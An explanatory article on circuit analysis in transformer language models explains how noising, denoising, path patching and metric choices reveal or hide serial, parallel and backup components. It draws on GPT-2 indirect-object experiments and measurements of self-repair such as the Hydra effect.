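# Serial and parallel dependencies in neural network circuits, and how backup pathways hide components

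## What a circuit map is and how its parts are tested

A circuit map is a claim about which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour and how those parts are connected. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, draw these maps for behaviours as narrow as copying a name or comparing two numbers. They do this mostly by experiment, disabling a part of a working network or restoring a part in a run that fails, and observing the output. A component is any part that can be disabled or restored in this way, from a single neuron to a whole layer.

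The effect of breaking a component depends on how the components are connected. If a behaviour needs several components to work, breaking any one of them stops it. But breaking a component may change very little when another can take over its role, and some components contribute almost nothing until another fails. A circuit map therefore depends on which interventions the experimenter chose as well as on the network.

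### The transformer as a running sum

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. A layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position on its own. Every head and every MLP layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back into it:

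new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector, and a matrix called the unembedding converts it into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is nearly a sum too, with one contribution from each component. The sum is not exact because normalisation divides by the overall size of the vector, which every component affects. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) fixes the divisor at its value in the intact run, so the contributions add up exactly.

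The shared stream also lets a component use the output of any earlier component, not just a neighbouring one, so even a small network has many possible connections, of which a circuit map keeps a few. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) cite an automated search that kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, as the circuit for a number-comparison task. Their working definition of a circuit is a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full network's performance. They add that the resulting circuit depends on how one defines the graph, selects the connections and measures the fit.

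### The indirect-object task

The running example is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and occurs twice. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small using a large set of such prompts, which they built from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

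The network does the task well. Across 100,000 prompts, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two was 3.56. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because much of the rest went to words other than the two names.

### Ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that no longer carries the information of interest. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with the component's output on another prompt.

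Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, because later components may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy in practice. Mean ablation can also insert a value that the component never produces. Bayat Makou and colleagues give the example of outputs that lie on a circle, whose mean is the centre. Resample ablation inserts an output that the component does produce, but it requires a suitable second prompt. Its results also vary a good deal with the prompt chosen, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternatives for each measurement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists a less common option, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least damages the network's predictions.

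These choices change what the experiment tests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the prompts. If a name comes next in every prompt, the information that a name comes next survives these ablations but not zero ablation. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Zero ablation of that connection deletes this information and resample ablation preserves it, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Further experiments can't settle which answer is right, because the experimenter has to decide whether working out positions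 is part of the task.

### Noising and denoising

More controlled experiments use a pair of prompts: a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a similar, corrupted prompt that does not. The experimenter runs the network on both and saves each component's output, called its activation. In noising, the experimenter runs the clean prompt again but replaces a component's activation with the one from the corrupted run, to see whether the behaviour breaks. In denoising, the experimenter puts a clean-run activation into a new run of the corrupted prompt, to see whether the behaviour returns. Both are commonly called activation patching, and noising is the same as resample ablation with the corrupted prompt as the source.

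In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that noising and denoising can identify different components in the same circuit. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

The corrupted prompt determines what either of them can find. If the second "John" in the example becomes "Mary", the right answer changes to "John" and everything else stays the same, so patching traces only what distinguishes the two cases. If three unrelated names replace the originals ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to"), no name is the obvious answer, and patching can find everything that depends on which names occur or on one being repeated. Neither corrupted prompt will reveal a component that responds only to the text being in English.

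"Noising" does not mean adding random noise. Causal tracing, an older method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to locate factual knowledge, adds random noise but is a denoising experiment. The experimenter creates the corrupted run by adding large Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key tokens, which spoils the answer, and then restores clean activations one place at a time to see which of them bring the answer back.

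Adding noise is a rough way to corrupt a prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with swapping the key tokens for similar ones. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, noise gave a peak effect in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping did. On indirect-object prompts, they looked at heads that direct an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name in clean runs. Swapping the names kept this pattern, with the names' roles exchanged. With noise, the heads directed 0.26 of their attention to the right name and 0.21 to the other, which suggests that the noise disrupted the mechanism itself as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens wherever the prompts allow it.

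### Direct and total effect

Patching a component normally changes the input of everything after it, so a single measurement combines the component's own effect with the responses of later components. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the output when all other components are held fixed. The total effect is the change in the output when later components can respond to the patch.

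In a hypothetical network, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.0. Head A contributes 2.0, a later head B contributes 0.5, and everything else contributes 0.5. Ablating A reduces its contribution to zero.

| | A | B | Everything else | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | |
| A ablated, B held fixed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 (direct effect) |
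| A ablated, B depends on A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 (total effect) |
| A ablated, B compensates | 0 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 (total effect) |

The direct effect is 2.0 regardless of what B does. The total effect is larger than 2.0 if B's contribution depends on A's output, and much smaller if B contributes more when A is removed. In the last row, B makes up 1.4 of the 2.0 lost, which researchers call self-repair.

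Holding a component at its intact-run output, so that it cannot react to an intervention elsewhere, is called freezing. It is the basis of path patching, the method with which Wang and colleagues separated one connection from the rest. They choose a sending head and a receiver, which may be the input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream. They run the network on the original prompt with every head frozen except the sender, whose output comes from the corrupted prompt, and record what now arrives at the receiver. In a last run on the original prompt they insert only that recorded value at the receiver and let everything after it recompute. Any change in the output must have passed along the chosen path. (In their version the MLP layers recompute in the first of these runs, so a "direct" path can still pass through an MLP layer, though not through another head.)

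Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuit structures that look identical under ordinary patching. Component A may influence the output only through component B, or A may influence it directly while B takes A's output and amplifies or dampens the result. Path patching can tell these structures apart because only the second has a direct connection from A to the output.

A component's measured effect may differ under other conditions. For example, patching a head might move the logit difference by 0.5, but by a different amount once an earlier head has changed. Patching one component at a time cannot in general test for this. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) test for it in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* by changing the earlier head and then measuring the later head's effect again. On one connection in the indirect-object circuit, the effect changed by only 2.62%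 of its typical size in the median run. This is reassuring for that connection, though they treat the result as exploratory.

### Choosing the measure

The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. It suits the architecture because each component adds its output to the residual stream and so contributes a share of the difference. It also filters out components that don't affect the choice between the two answers, such as a head that raises the scores of all names equally. That head matters for the sentence, but it raises the scores for Mary and John by the same amount, so its effect cancels out.

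Measuring effects in probability distorts these shares. Heimersheim and Nanda calculate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. The same addition raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, but one of 15% to about 57%. A component can therefore look decisive merely because other components have already raised the answer's logit to the range where probability rises steeply.

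Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda found one such head in GPT-2 small. In their corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching this head lowered it by 0.022, too little to meet their threshold for detection, but they could detect the head using the logit difference.

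Accuracy is an even coarser measure. The two names' logits differ by 3.56 on average, so a component that contributes a whole logit could be removed and the model would still answer most prompts correctly. Accuracy can also overstate a component's importance. When one of many contributors has just enough effect to change the answer, it seems to be the only one that matters.

The logit difference can also make a patch that breaks the network look partly successful. Researchers often rescale the difference so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run. Suppose it is −3.5 in the corrupted run and +3.5 in the clean one. A patch that breaks the network and leaves both names with equal logits gives a difference of zero, which rescales to 0.5, as if the patch had restored half the behaviour. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the error.

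### When removal changes almost nothing

A finished map is judged on faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full network's behaviour. Completeness is whether the circuit contains everything that matters, including backups, so that it responds to damage as the full network does. Some papers use "completeness" for a simpler test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as the share of performance left after ablating the circuit itself, so a perfect circuit scores 0.

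A circuit can meet one of the two criteria but not the other. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 story prompts in a small network built for interpretability research. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the circuits reached at least 95% faithfulness, but ablating the circuit cut the probability of the right word to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some prompts, a few neurons were enough to produce the word, but the network still produced it quite well without them.

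Ablating a component can do less harm than its direct effect suggests. McGrath and colleagues found this for most prompts and layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. They had expected at least as much harm, because ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also break whatever depends on it. The starkest example comes from the indirect-object task. Wang and colleagues knocked out, all at once, the three heads that contribute most strongly and directly to the right name, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

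## How serial and parallel structures respond to noising and denoising

A component can look unimportant under noising but important under denoising, or the reverse. One of the three heads that Wang and colleagues knocked out is L9H9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting both from 0), which copies the right name to the output. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched it on 1,000 indirect-object prompts, each paired with a corrupted prompt that used unrelated names. Noising L9H9 lowered the logit difference by only 0.29 on average, while denoising it raised the difference by 2.58. L5H5, an earlier head that helps to detect that a name occurs twice, showed the opposite pattern, with an effect of 1.08 under noising and 0.02 under denoising. Among the network's 144 heads, L9H9 ranks 12th by noising and first by denoising, while L5H5 ranks second by noising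 and 19th by denoising.

These disagreements follow from how components combine, and a case with two inputs is enough to derive them.

### Two inputs

Heimersheim and Nanda imagine components A, B and C inside a larger network, where only C affects the output directly. In an AND gate, C works only if both A and B provide the right input, while in an OR gate either is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the additive gate, in which each input contributes its own share.

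Let f(a, b) be the strength of the behaviour, where a is 1 if input A has its clean-run value and 0 if it has its corrupted-run value, and b is defined the same way for input B. Noising A changes a from 1 to 0 while b stays at 1, and denoising A changes a from 0 to 1 while b stays at 0.

noising effect of A = f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)

denoising effect of A = f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)

| Gate | f(1, 1) | f(0, 1) | f(1, 0) | f(0, 0) | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
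|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In an AND gate, noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A has no effect because B is still corrupted. In an OR gate, noising A has no effect because B is still clean, but denoising A restores the behaviour even though B is still corrupted. The same holds for B by symmetry. Noising each component in turn will therefore identify both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, and denoising each in turn will do the reverse. Either method will identify both inputs of an additive gate.

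The interaction in the last column is the noising effect minus the denoising effect:

interaction = f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) − f(1, 0) + f(0, 0)

The interaction measures how much A's effect depends on B, since noising tests A while B is clean and denoising tests A while B is corrupted. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the same relation holds for any transformer component if b stands for everything that reaches the later layers without passing through that component. The interaction is about −2.3 for L9H9 and +1.1 for L5H5, so on average L9H9 behaves like an input to an OR gate and L5H5 like an input to an AND gate.

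Very simple networks can contain all three gates. Chen and colleagues built a one-layer toy transformer in which two heads each add a constant to the residual stream and an activation function m processes the sum x. They used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. In the first two rows below, each head adds 1.

| Gate | Activation function | Output with both heads | Output with one head | Output with neither |
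|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | m(x) = ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive (one head adds 1.5) | m(x) = ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

The heads do much the same thing in every row, but the later computation differs. A threshold makes an AND gate, a ceiling makes an OR gate, and a linear function makes an additive gate. Examining a head alone therefore cannot show which kind of gate it feeds.

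Trained networks have smoother functions than these, and their interactions take values between the extremes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the size:

interaction = (change in the component) × (average curvature of the later computation) × (change in everything that bypasses it)

The two changes are vectors and the curvature is a matrix, so the product is a single number. It is zero if the later computation is linear between the clean and corrupted values, or if the corruption affects only the component or only its surroundings. Researchers often benchmark circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. In 99 of 129 such transformers, the interaction was practically zero for every component and prompt pair, so a method that patches in only one direction could do well on these benchmarks and still miss important parts of a trained network.

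The sign of the interaction doesn't identify the gate by itself. Head L10H7 works against the right answer in both the clean and corrupted runs. Noising it raises the logit difference by 1.25, and denoising it lowers the difference by 1.61. Its interaction is therefore about +0.4, the same sign as for an AND gate, but only because the head does less harm in the clean run. Distinguishing such a head from L5H5 requires both effects, not just their difference.

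### Chains

As a real-world example of an AND gate, Heimersheim and Nanda mention a later attention head that depends on an earlier one. That kind of serial dependence is not enough to make denoising fail. Consider a pure chain, in which each part needs only the part before it:

input → A → B → C → output

Noising A makes B and C recompute from a corrupted value, which breaks the behaviour, while denoising A makes them recompute from a clean value, which restores it. Noising or denoising B or C changes the behaviour in the same way, so both methods measure the full effect of every link. Nothing bypasses A, so the interaction is zero.

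Now suppose that C also needs the output of D, a component outside the chain. Denoising A makes B clean, but C still receives a corrupted value from D, so the behaviour does not return. Denoising C still restores it. However long the chain is, denoising misses an early component only when a later one also needs another input that is still corrupted.

In a transformer this situation is common, because every component can use the outputs of all earlier ones. L5H5 is probably an example. The corrupted prompts in that experiment contained neither "Mary" nor "John". Restoring L5H5 may give later heads the position of the repeated name, but the prompt contains no "Mary" for them to copy.

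Noising components in pairs can also reveal interactions. With two inputs, the interaction equals the sum of the two single noising effects minus the effect of noising both. For an AND gate this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, because breaking the second input does no further harm. Vaidvanathan and colleagues applied the test to the four heads that steer L9H9 and similar heads away from the repeated name, pairing each with nine heads that help detect the repetition. In all 36 pairs, noising both heads did less damage than the two single effects added together.

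They interpret this as a serial dependency of the AND type. But a pure chain gives the same result, because patching C overwrites whatever A passed to it, so noising A as well changes nothing. Denoising the earlier component can distinguish the two, since it restores the behaviour in a pure chain but not at an AND gate whose other input is corrupted. In this experiment, denoising any of the nine detecting heads had almost no positive effect, which supports the AND interpretation.

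### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate these points with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Attention head L0H0 copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the next layer, neuron L1N42 responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component affects this completion. The corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

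Noising finds all the parts, because the prediction fails if the experimenter corrupts the vector for "Nobel", the vector for "Peace", the head's output or the neuron's output. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings "Nobel" to the right position, but the prediction still fails because a random word remains in place of "Peace". Restoring the vector for "Peace" fails because "Nobel" is missing. Restoring the neuron's output succeeds because the neuron had already combined both words in the clean run. An experimenter who only denoised might therefore report that the circuit consists of one neuron.

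Neither experiment shows where "Peace" enters. The head might need it, or the neuron, or both. Path patching can settle this because it changes one connection at a time. In the example, it is enough to restore two connections together:

- "Nobel" → L0H0
- "Peace" → L1N42

So the head does not need "Peace". The noising experiment corrupts every connection except those on the map and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. It has to leave three connections clean: the two above and the one from L0H0 to L1N42. Denoising did not need to restore the third, because a clean "Nobel" makes the head's output clean, and the head passes that output to the neuron.

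This is what Heimersheim and Nanda mean when they write that denoising identifies a cross-section of a circuit. A cross-section is a set of places that together intercept all the necessary information on its way to the output. Once these are clean, everything after them becomes clean too, and it no longer matters what happened before. The Nobel circuit has several cross-sections:

- the vectors for "Nobel" and "Peace"
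- the output of L0H0 and the vector for "Peace"
- the output of L1N42

Restoring any one of these sets brings "Prize" back, though none of them is the whole circuit. Noising instead identifies the components the network needs, wherever they are along the route. Here those components make up the whole circuit, but only because it has no backup components.

A stricter test checks what each connection needs to carry. The experimenter runs the route from "Nobel" through the head to the neuron with activations from a prompt in which only "Nobel" is right, and the connection from "Peace" to the neuron with activations from a prompt in which only "Peace" is right. If the network still predicts "Prize", each route needs to carry only the word assigned to it in the map. This is essentially causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022 to check hypotheses about circuits.

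### Redundant components and dormant backups

Parallel components are redundant if they do the same job at the same time and either alone would suffice. Let x be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Two redundant components A and B both have the activation x, and the behaviour appears if at least one of them is active. This is the OR gate from the first table, so noising either one alone leaves the behaviour intact, and denoising either one alone restores it.

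The activations follow a different rule when the backup is dormant. The primary component P has activation x, and the backup Q is active only if x is 1 and P is inactive. Q is inactive in the clean run because P is active, and in the corrupted run because x is 0. Its activation is therefore 0 in both runs, so patching Q in either direction changes nothing.

| Component | Clean-run activation | Corrupted-run activation | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
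|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant component A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Redundant component B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Primary component P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dormant backup Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. This describes the primary component P well, since noising P has no effect because its backup Q takes over, and denoising P restores the behaviour. In a true OR gate, denoising Q would also restore the behaviour, but Q is inactive in the clean run, so there is no useful activation to patch in.

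The experimenter has to disable P first to expose Q. Q then becomes active, and disabling it too breaks the behaviour. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that measuring single components in the intact network can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Methods for finding such backups therefore measure components again after removing others.

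The table also shows that P and a redundant component give identical results. Freezing a suspected partner can distinguish them. The behaviour survives the noising of A when B is frozen in its active state, and noising P breaks the behaviour when Q is frozen in its silent state.

Real components are rarely perfect examples of either type. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated two early MLP layers of GPT-2 small on prompts whose correct completion is a later year, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Ablating one layer lowered their measure of performance by 0.37 and ablating the other by 0.52, but ablating both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum. The two layers partly overlap, so each matters more when the other is missing. Single ablations detect both layers but understate their combined effect.

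Head L10H2 in the indirect-object circuit is closer to a dormant backup. Noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.05 in the intact network, but by 0.31 once the three main name-copying heads are disabled. L10H10 is a weaker candidate because noising those three heads hardly changes its effect, even though its own noising effect (0.11) is far below its denoising effect (0.48). This gap, a negative interaction, shows that L10H10 overlaps with something in the network but doesn't identify what.

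Noising and denoising both miss some redundant components, even though these are active in the clean run. Suppose the behaviour needs (A or B) and also C. Noising A alone has no effect because B remains, and denoising A alone has no effect because C is still corrupted. Noising A and B together would reveal both, and denoising A and C together would reveal A.

Chen and colleagues used noising and denoising to sort the connections in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. They classed a connection as AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. The inputs of AND gates mostly came from components with different functions. For instance, heads that recognise repeated patterns took input both from heads that detect duplicate words and from heads that attend to the previous word. The inputs of OR gates almost always had the same function, as one would expect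 of interchangeable parts.

The derivations above suggest two cautions about this method. Noising and denoising both detect the links of a pure chain, so the method classifies these links as additive even though nothing is being added. The definition allows this because an additive gate may have a single input. The method would also leave a connection from a perfectly dormant backup out of every class.

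### What a successful patch does not show

Redundancy also limits what an experimenter can conclude from a successful patch. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the common practice of calling a set of components "the" mechanism for a behaviour because patching them changes it. The patch shows that intervening on these components is sufficient to change the behaviour, but other pathways might work equally well, and the behaviour might survive without these components. The paper recommends testing in both directions as a practical step towards addressing this problem.

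*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) models this mathematically for networks that make a yes-or-no decision. Several carriers push the decision one way or the other, each by its weight β times its activation α. Patching a carrier changes its push by β times the difference between its activations on the two prompts, while ablating it removes β times its activation on the current prompt. These two quantities need not be related, so one result can't be used to predict the other.

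For example, suppose three carriers each push towards "no" with strength 1, and on another prompt each would push towards "yes" with strength 4. Patching in one carrier's value from the other prompt changes the total from −3 to +2 and flips the decision. Ablating one carrier changes the total to −2, so the answer is still "no". The contributions add up, and the two results seem to contradict each other only because the score records just whether the decision flips. A continuous measure would show both changes.

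### Choosing the corrupted prompts

The choice of corrupted prompts can turn one structure into another. If the Nobel experiment replaces only "Nobel" and keeps "Peace", the neuron's second input is clean in both runs. This leaves a pure chain from "Nobel" through the head to the neuron, and denoising now finds every link. In the notation above, b is always 1, so the denoising effect becomes f(1, 1) − f(0, 1), the same as the noising effect. However, neither noising nor denoising can now detect the role of "Peace", because patching it replaces a vector with an identical one. A second set of corrupted prompts that keeps "Nobel" and replaces "Peace" can reveal that role.

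Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an indirect-object prompt. The table shows them applied to the running example, where the names are Mary, John and John again.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Bob | The names, but not their pattern | Where the network represents the names |
| John, Mary, Mary | The right answer, but not its position | The name of the indirect object |
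| Mary, John, Mary | The right answer and its position | The name and the position of the indirect object |
| Mary, John, Alice | No name occurs twice | The detection of the repeated name |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the names and the repetition | All the parts that depend on any of these |

Comparing rows narrows down what a component does. A component that tracks only the position of the right answer should show up with "Mary, John, Mary" but not with "John, Mary, Mary". *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses the same approach for multiple-choice questions. One corruption swaps the symbol of the correct option and another swaps its content, which lets researchers study separately how a network picks an answer and how it finds the matching symbol.

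Measurements on GPT-2 small confirm that noising and denoising give more similar results when the corruption is narrow. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by their noising effects and again by their denoising effects. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 when the corrupted prompts swapped the two names and 0.51 when they used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the network, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

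The map can be incomplete even when the two directions agree. With swapped names, even noising left all four heads of L5H5's type out of the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit. A name occurs twice in both prompts, so much of what these heads detect probably stays the same. Zhang and Nanda also missed heads when they swapped names and denoised one head at a time. With logit difference as the metric, only one of the three main name-copying heads and neither of the two heads that detect duplicates passed their threshold. All the heads that did pass belonged to the published circuit.

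Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow corruptions for exploring a circuit and wide ones for confirming it. Narrow corruptions help show what a single component tracks. They also give denoising the extra sensitivity it needs, but make noising less sensitive. To confirm a finished circuit, the experimenter should test its faithfulness by noising everything outside it, using prompts that vary whatever the circuit is supposed to depend on. A narrow corruption would make this test too easy to pass, because it leaves much of the information outside the circuit intact.

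Even with wide corruptions, a map will pass the test if it contains only one of two redundant components or omits a dormant backup. If a map leaves out the components that work against the right answer along with half of the helpful ones, the errors can cancel, and the circuit appears to reproduce the behaviour in full. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. One proposal is to compare the full distributions of predicted words, which penalises deviations in either direction but also registers differences unrelated to the task.

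Patching cannot trace anything that is the same on both prompts, and even wide corruptions leave some things unchanged, such as the language. A patching result also does not support claims about other kinds of prompts. It also helps to check that the corrupted run fails, because if the corruption spares one of two redundant routes, the behaviour remains and denoising has nothing to restore.

### Choosing a direction and reading the results

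Noising is the usual default, and it is a sensible first choice if the task requires the network to combine several pieces of information. Denoising is better if several components probably do the same job. Experimenters often know too little about the task to choose, but they can test every component in both directions with only twice as many patched runs. For large networks, Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to individual heads and MLP layers, and finally to paths.

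| Noising effect | Denoising effect | Structures that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Link in a pure chain; additive contributor; component that comes after an AND gate |
| Large | Near zero | Input to an AND gate whose other input is corrupted |
| Near zero | Large | Redundant component; primary component with a backup |
| Near zero | Near zero | Irrelevant component; dormant backup; redundant component that feeds an AND gate; component that the corruption does not affect |

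Papers scale their noising and denoising scores differently. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each component a sufficiency score from denoising and a necessity score from noising. Both scores are 0 if the patched run behaves like the corrupted run and 1 if it behaves like the clean run. A component is therefore sufficient if its sufficiency score is high, but necessary if its necessity score is low. An input to a perfect AND gate scores 0 on both, and an input to a perfect OR gate scores 1 on both. On this scale, the interaction is 1 − sufficiency − necessity.

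A component's place in the table can also vary from prompt to prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the average effect. With 1,000 prompts the averages are still precise, but a head that looks like part of an OR gate on average may behave quite differently on a particular prompt.

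## Measuring how much a network compensates for a removed part

Researchers measure self-repair, the part of a lost direct effect that later components make up, in three steps:

1. They run the intact network and record the component's direct effect on the logit of the right answer.
2. They ablate the component, let everything after it recompute, and record the new logit and the component's new direct effect.
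3. They subtract the change in the direct effect from the change in the logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write this as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the total effect of the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the component's direct effect. If nothing later in the network reacted, the two changes would be equal and self-repair would be zero. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the right token, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The ablated head contributes roughly nothing, so ΔDE is −0.5 and self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

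Under zero ablation, ΔDE exactly equals the negative of the original direct effect. Under resample ablation, the two are approximately equal, because a head's output on an unrelated text rarely supports the same next word. Researchers also subtract the average logit from every logit, because adding the same number to all logits doesn't change the probabilities. This centring is unnecessary when they measure the logit difference.

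For a component with a direct effect of 0.5, the formula can give quite different results:

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components work worse without it (breakage) |
| −0.5 | 0 | Nothing reacts, or the reactions cancel out |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Complete repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the answer's logit rises |

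When a component lowers the correct answer's logit, compensation for its removal gives a negative self-repair value. If the component's direct effect is −0.5, removing it should raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.3. A self-repair value is therefore hard to interpret without the direct effect.

A positive self-repair value doesn't prove that another component replaced the ablated one. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first also stops the second from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The formula then gives 0.7x of self-repair, although nothing has replaced the first component.

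The formula also measures only the repair of direct effects. Suppose a head affects the logit only through later heads, so its direct effect is zero. If removing it lowers the logit by 1, the formula gives −1, which counts as breakage, even if the logit would have fallen by 2 without a backup.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues made the first large measurement in 2023, using a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", whose correct completion is "baseball". For each prompt, they calculated the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP layer on the logit of the model's top prediction. They then resample-ablated one whole layer at a time, using activations from 15 other prompts, and recalculated the direct effects of all layers.

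In their main examples, McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer with a large direct effect, such as layer 18, and the direct effect of attention layer 20 grew. The other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the top prediction, lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues called the increase in the later attention layer's direct effect the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

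To measure the whole response, they added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers. For each ablated layer, they fitted a straight line relating this sum to the layer's own direct effect across prompts. The variance explained by the fit shows how predictable the compensation is, while the slope shows how much of the loss it covers.

The downstream changes were most predictable at attention layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of their variance. That figure is separate from the share of the loss that the network recovered. The slope was below 1 at every layer past layer 13. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the network restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a contribution of 1.0 from one of these layers would lower the final logit by about 0.3.

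The relationship was weak at both ends of the network. Ablating early layers did great damage, but those layers had almost no direct effect for later layers to replace. The last layers had few layers after them that could compensate.

These figures describe one model on one kind of prompt. They also describe whole attention layers, whereas a circuit map usually names single heads.

### Single heads on ordinary text

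Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs for single heads and outside selected prompts. They resample-ablated each head separately in Pythia-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter research model, on a million tokens of its training data. They compared each head's average direct effect with the average change in the logit of the correct next token. Without self-repair, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.1 would lower the logit by 0.1. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the direct effect, and the same was true in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

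A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so averages over all tokens mostly reflect tokens where the head does very little. Rushing and Nanda therefore also measured each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers showed substantial self-repair, but the amount varied widely, even within a layer. Self-repair also occurred for some heads in the last layer, where only the final normalisation could compensate.

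Compensation varied even more from token to token within a single head. Rushing and Nanda plotted results on 5,000 individual tokens for four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed clear self-repair on average, but the amount the network made up on individual tokens ranged from almost none of the loss to more than all of it. For the other two, the head's direct effect barely predicted how much the logit changed when the head was removed. One of these, L20H14, often had a large direct effect, which suggests that the network compensates almost completely for its removal.

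Results are noisy even when only single heads are removed, although the noise in earlier results had been suspected to come from the more drastic step of removing a whole layer. This noise rules out any simple rule, such as 70% repair for all late heads. The 70% from the Hydra study is an average for the middle layers of one model, so multiplying a head's measured effect by a fixed factor will not recover its true importance.

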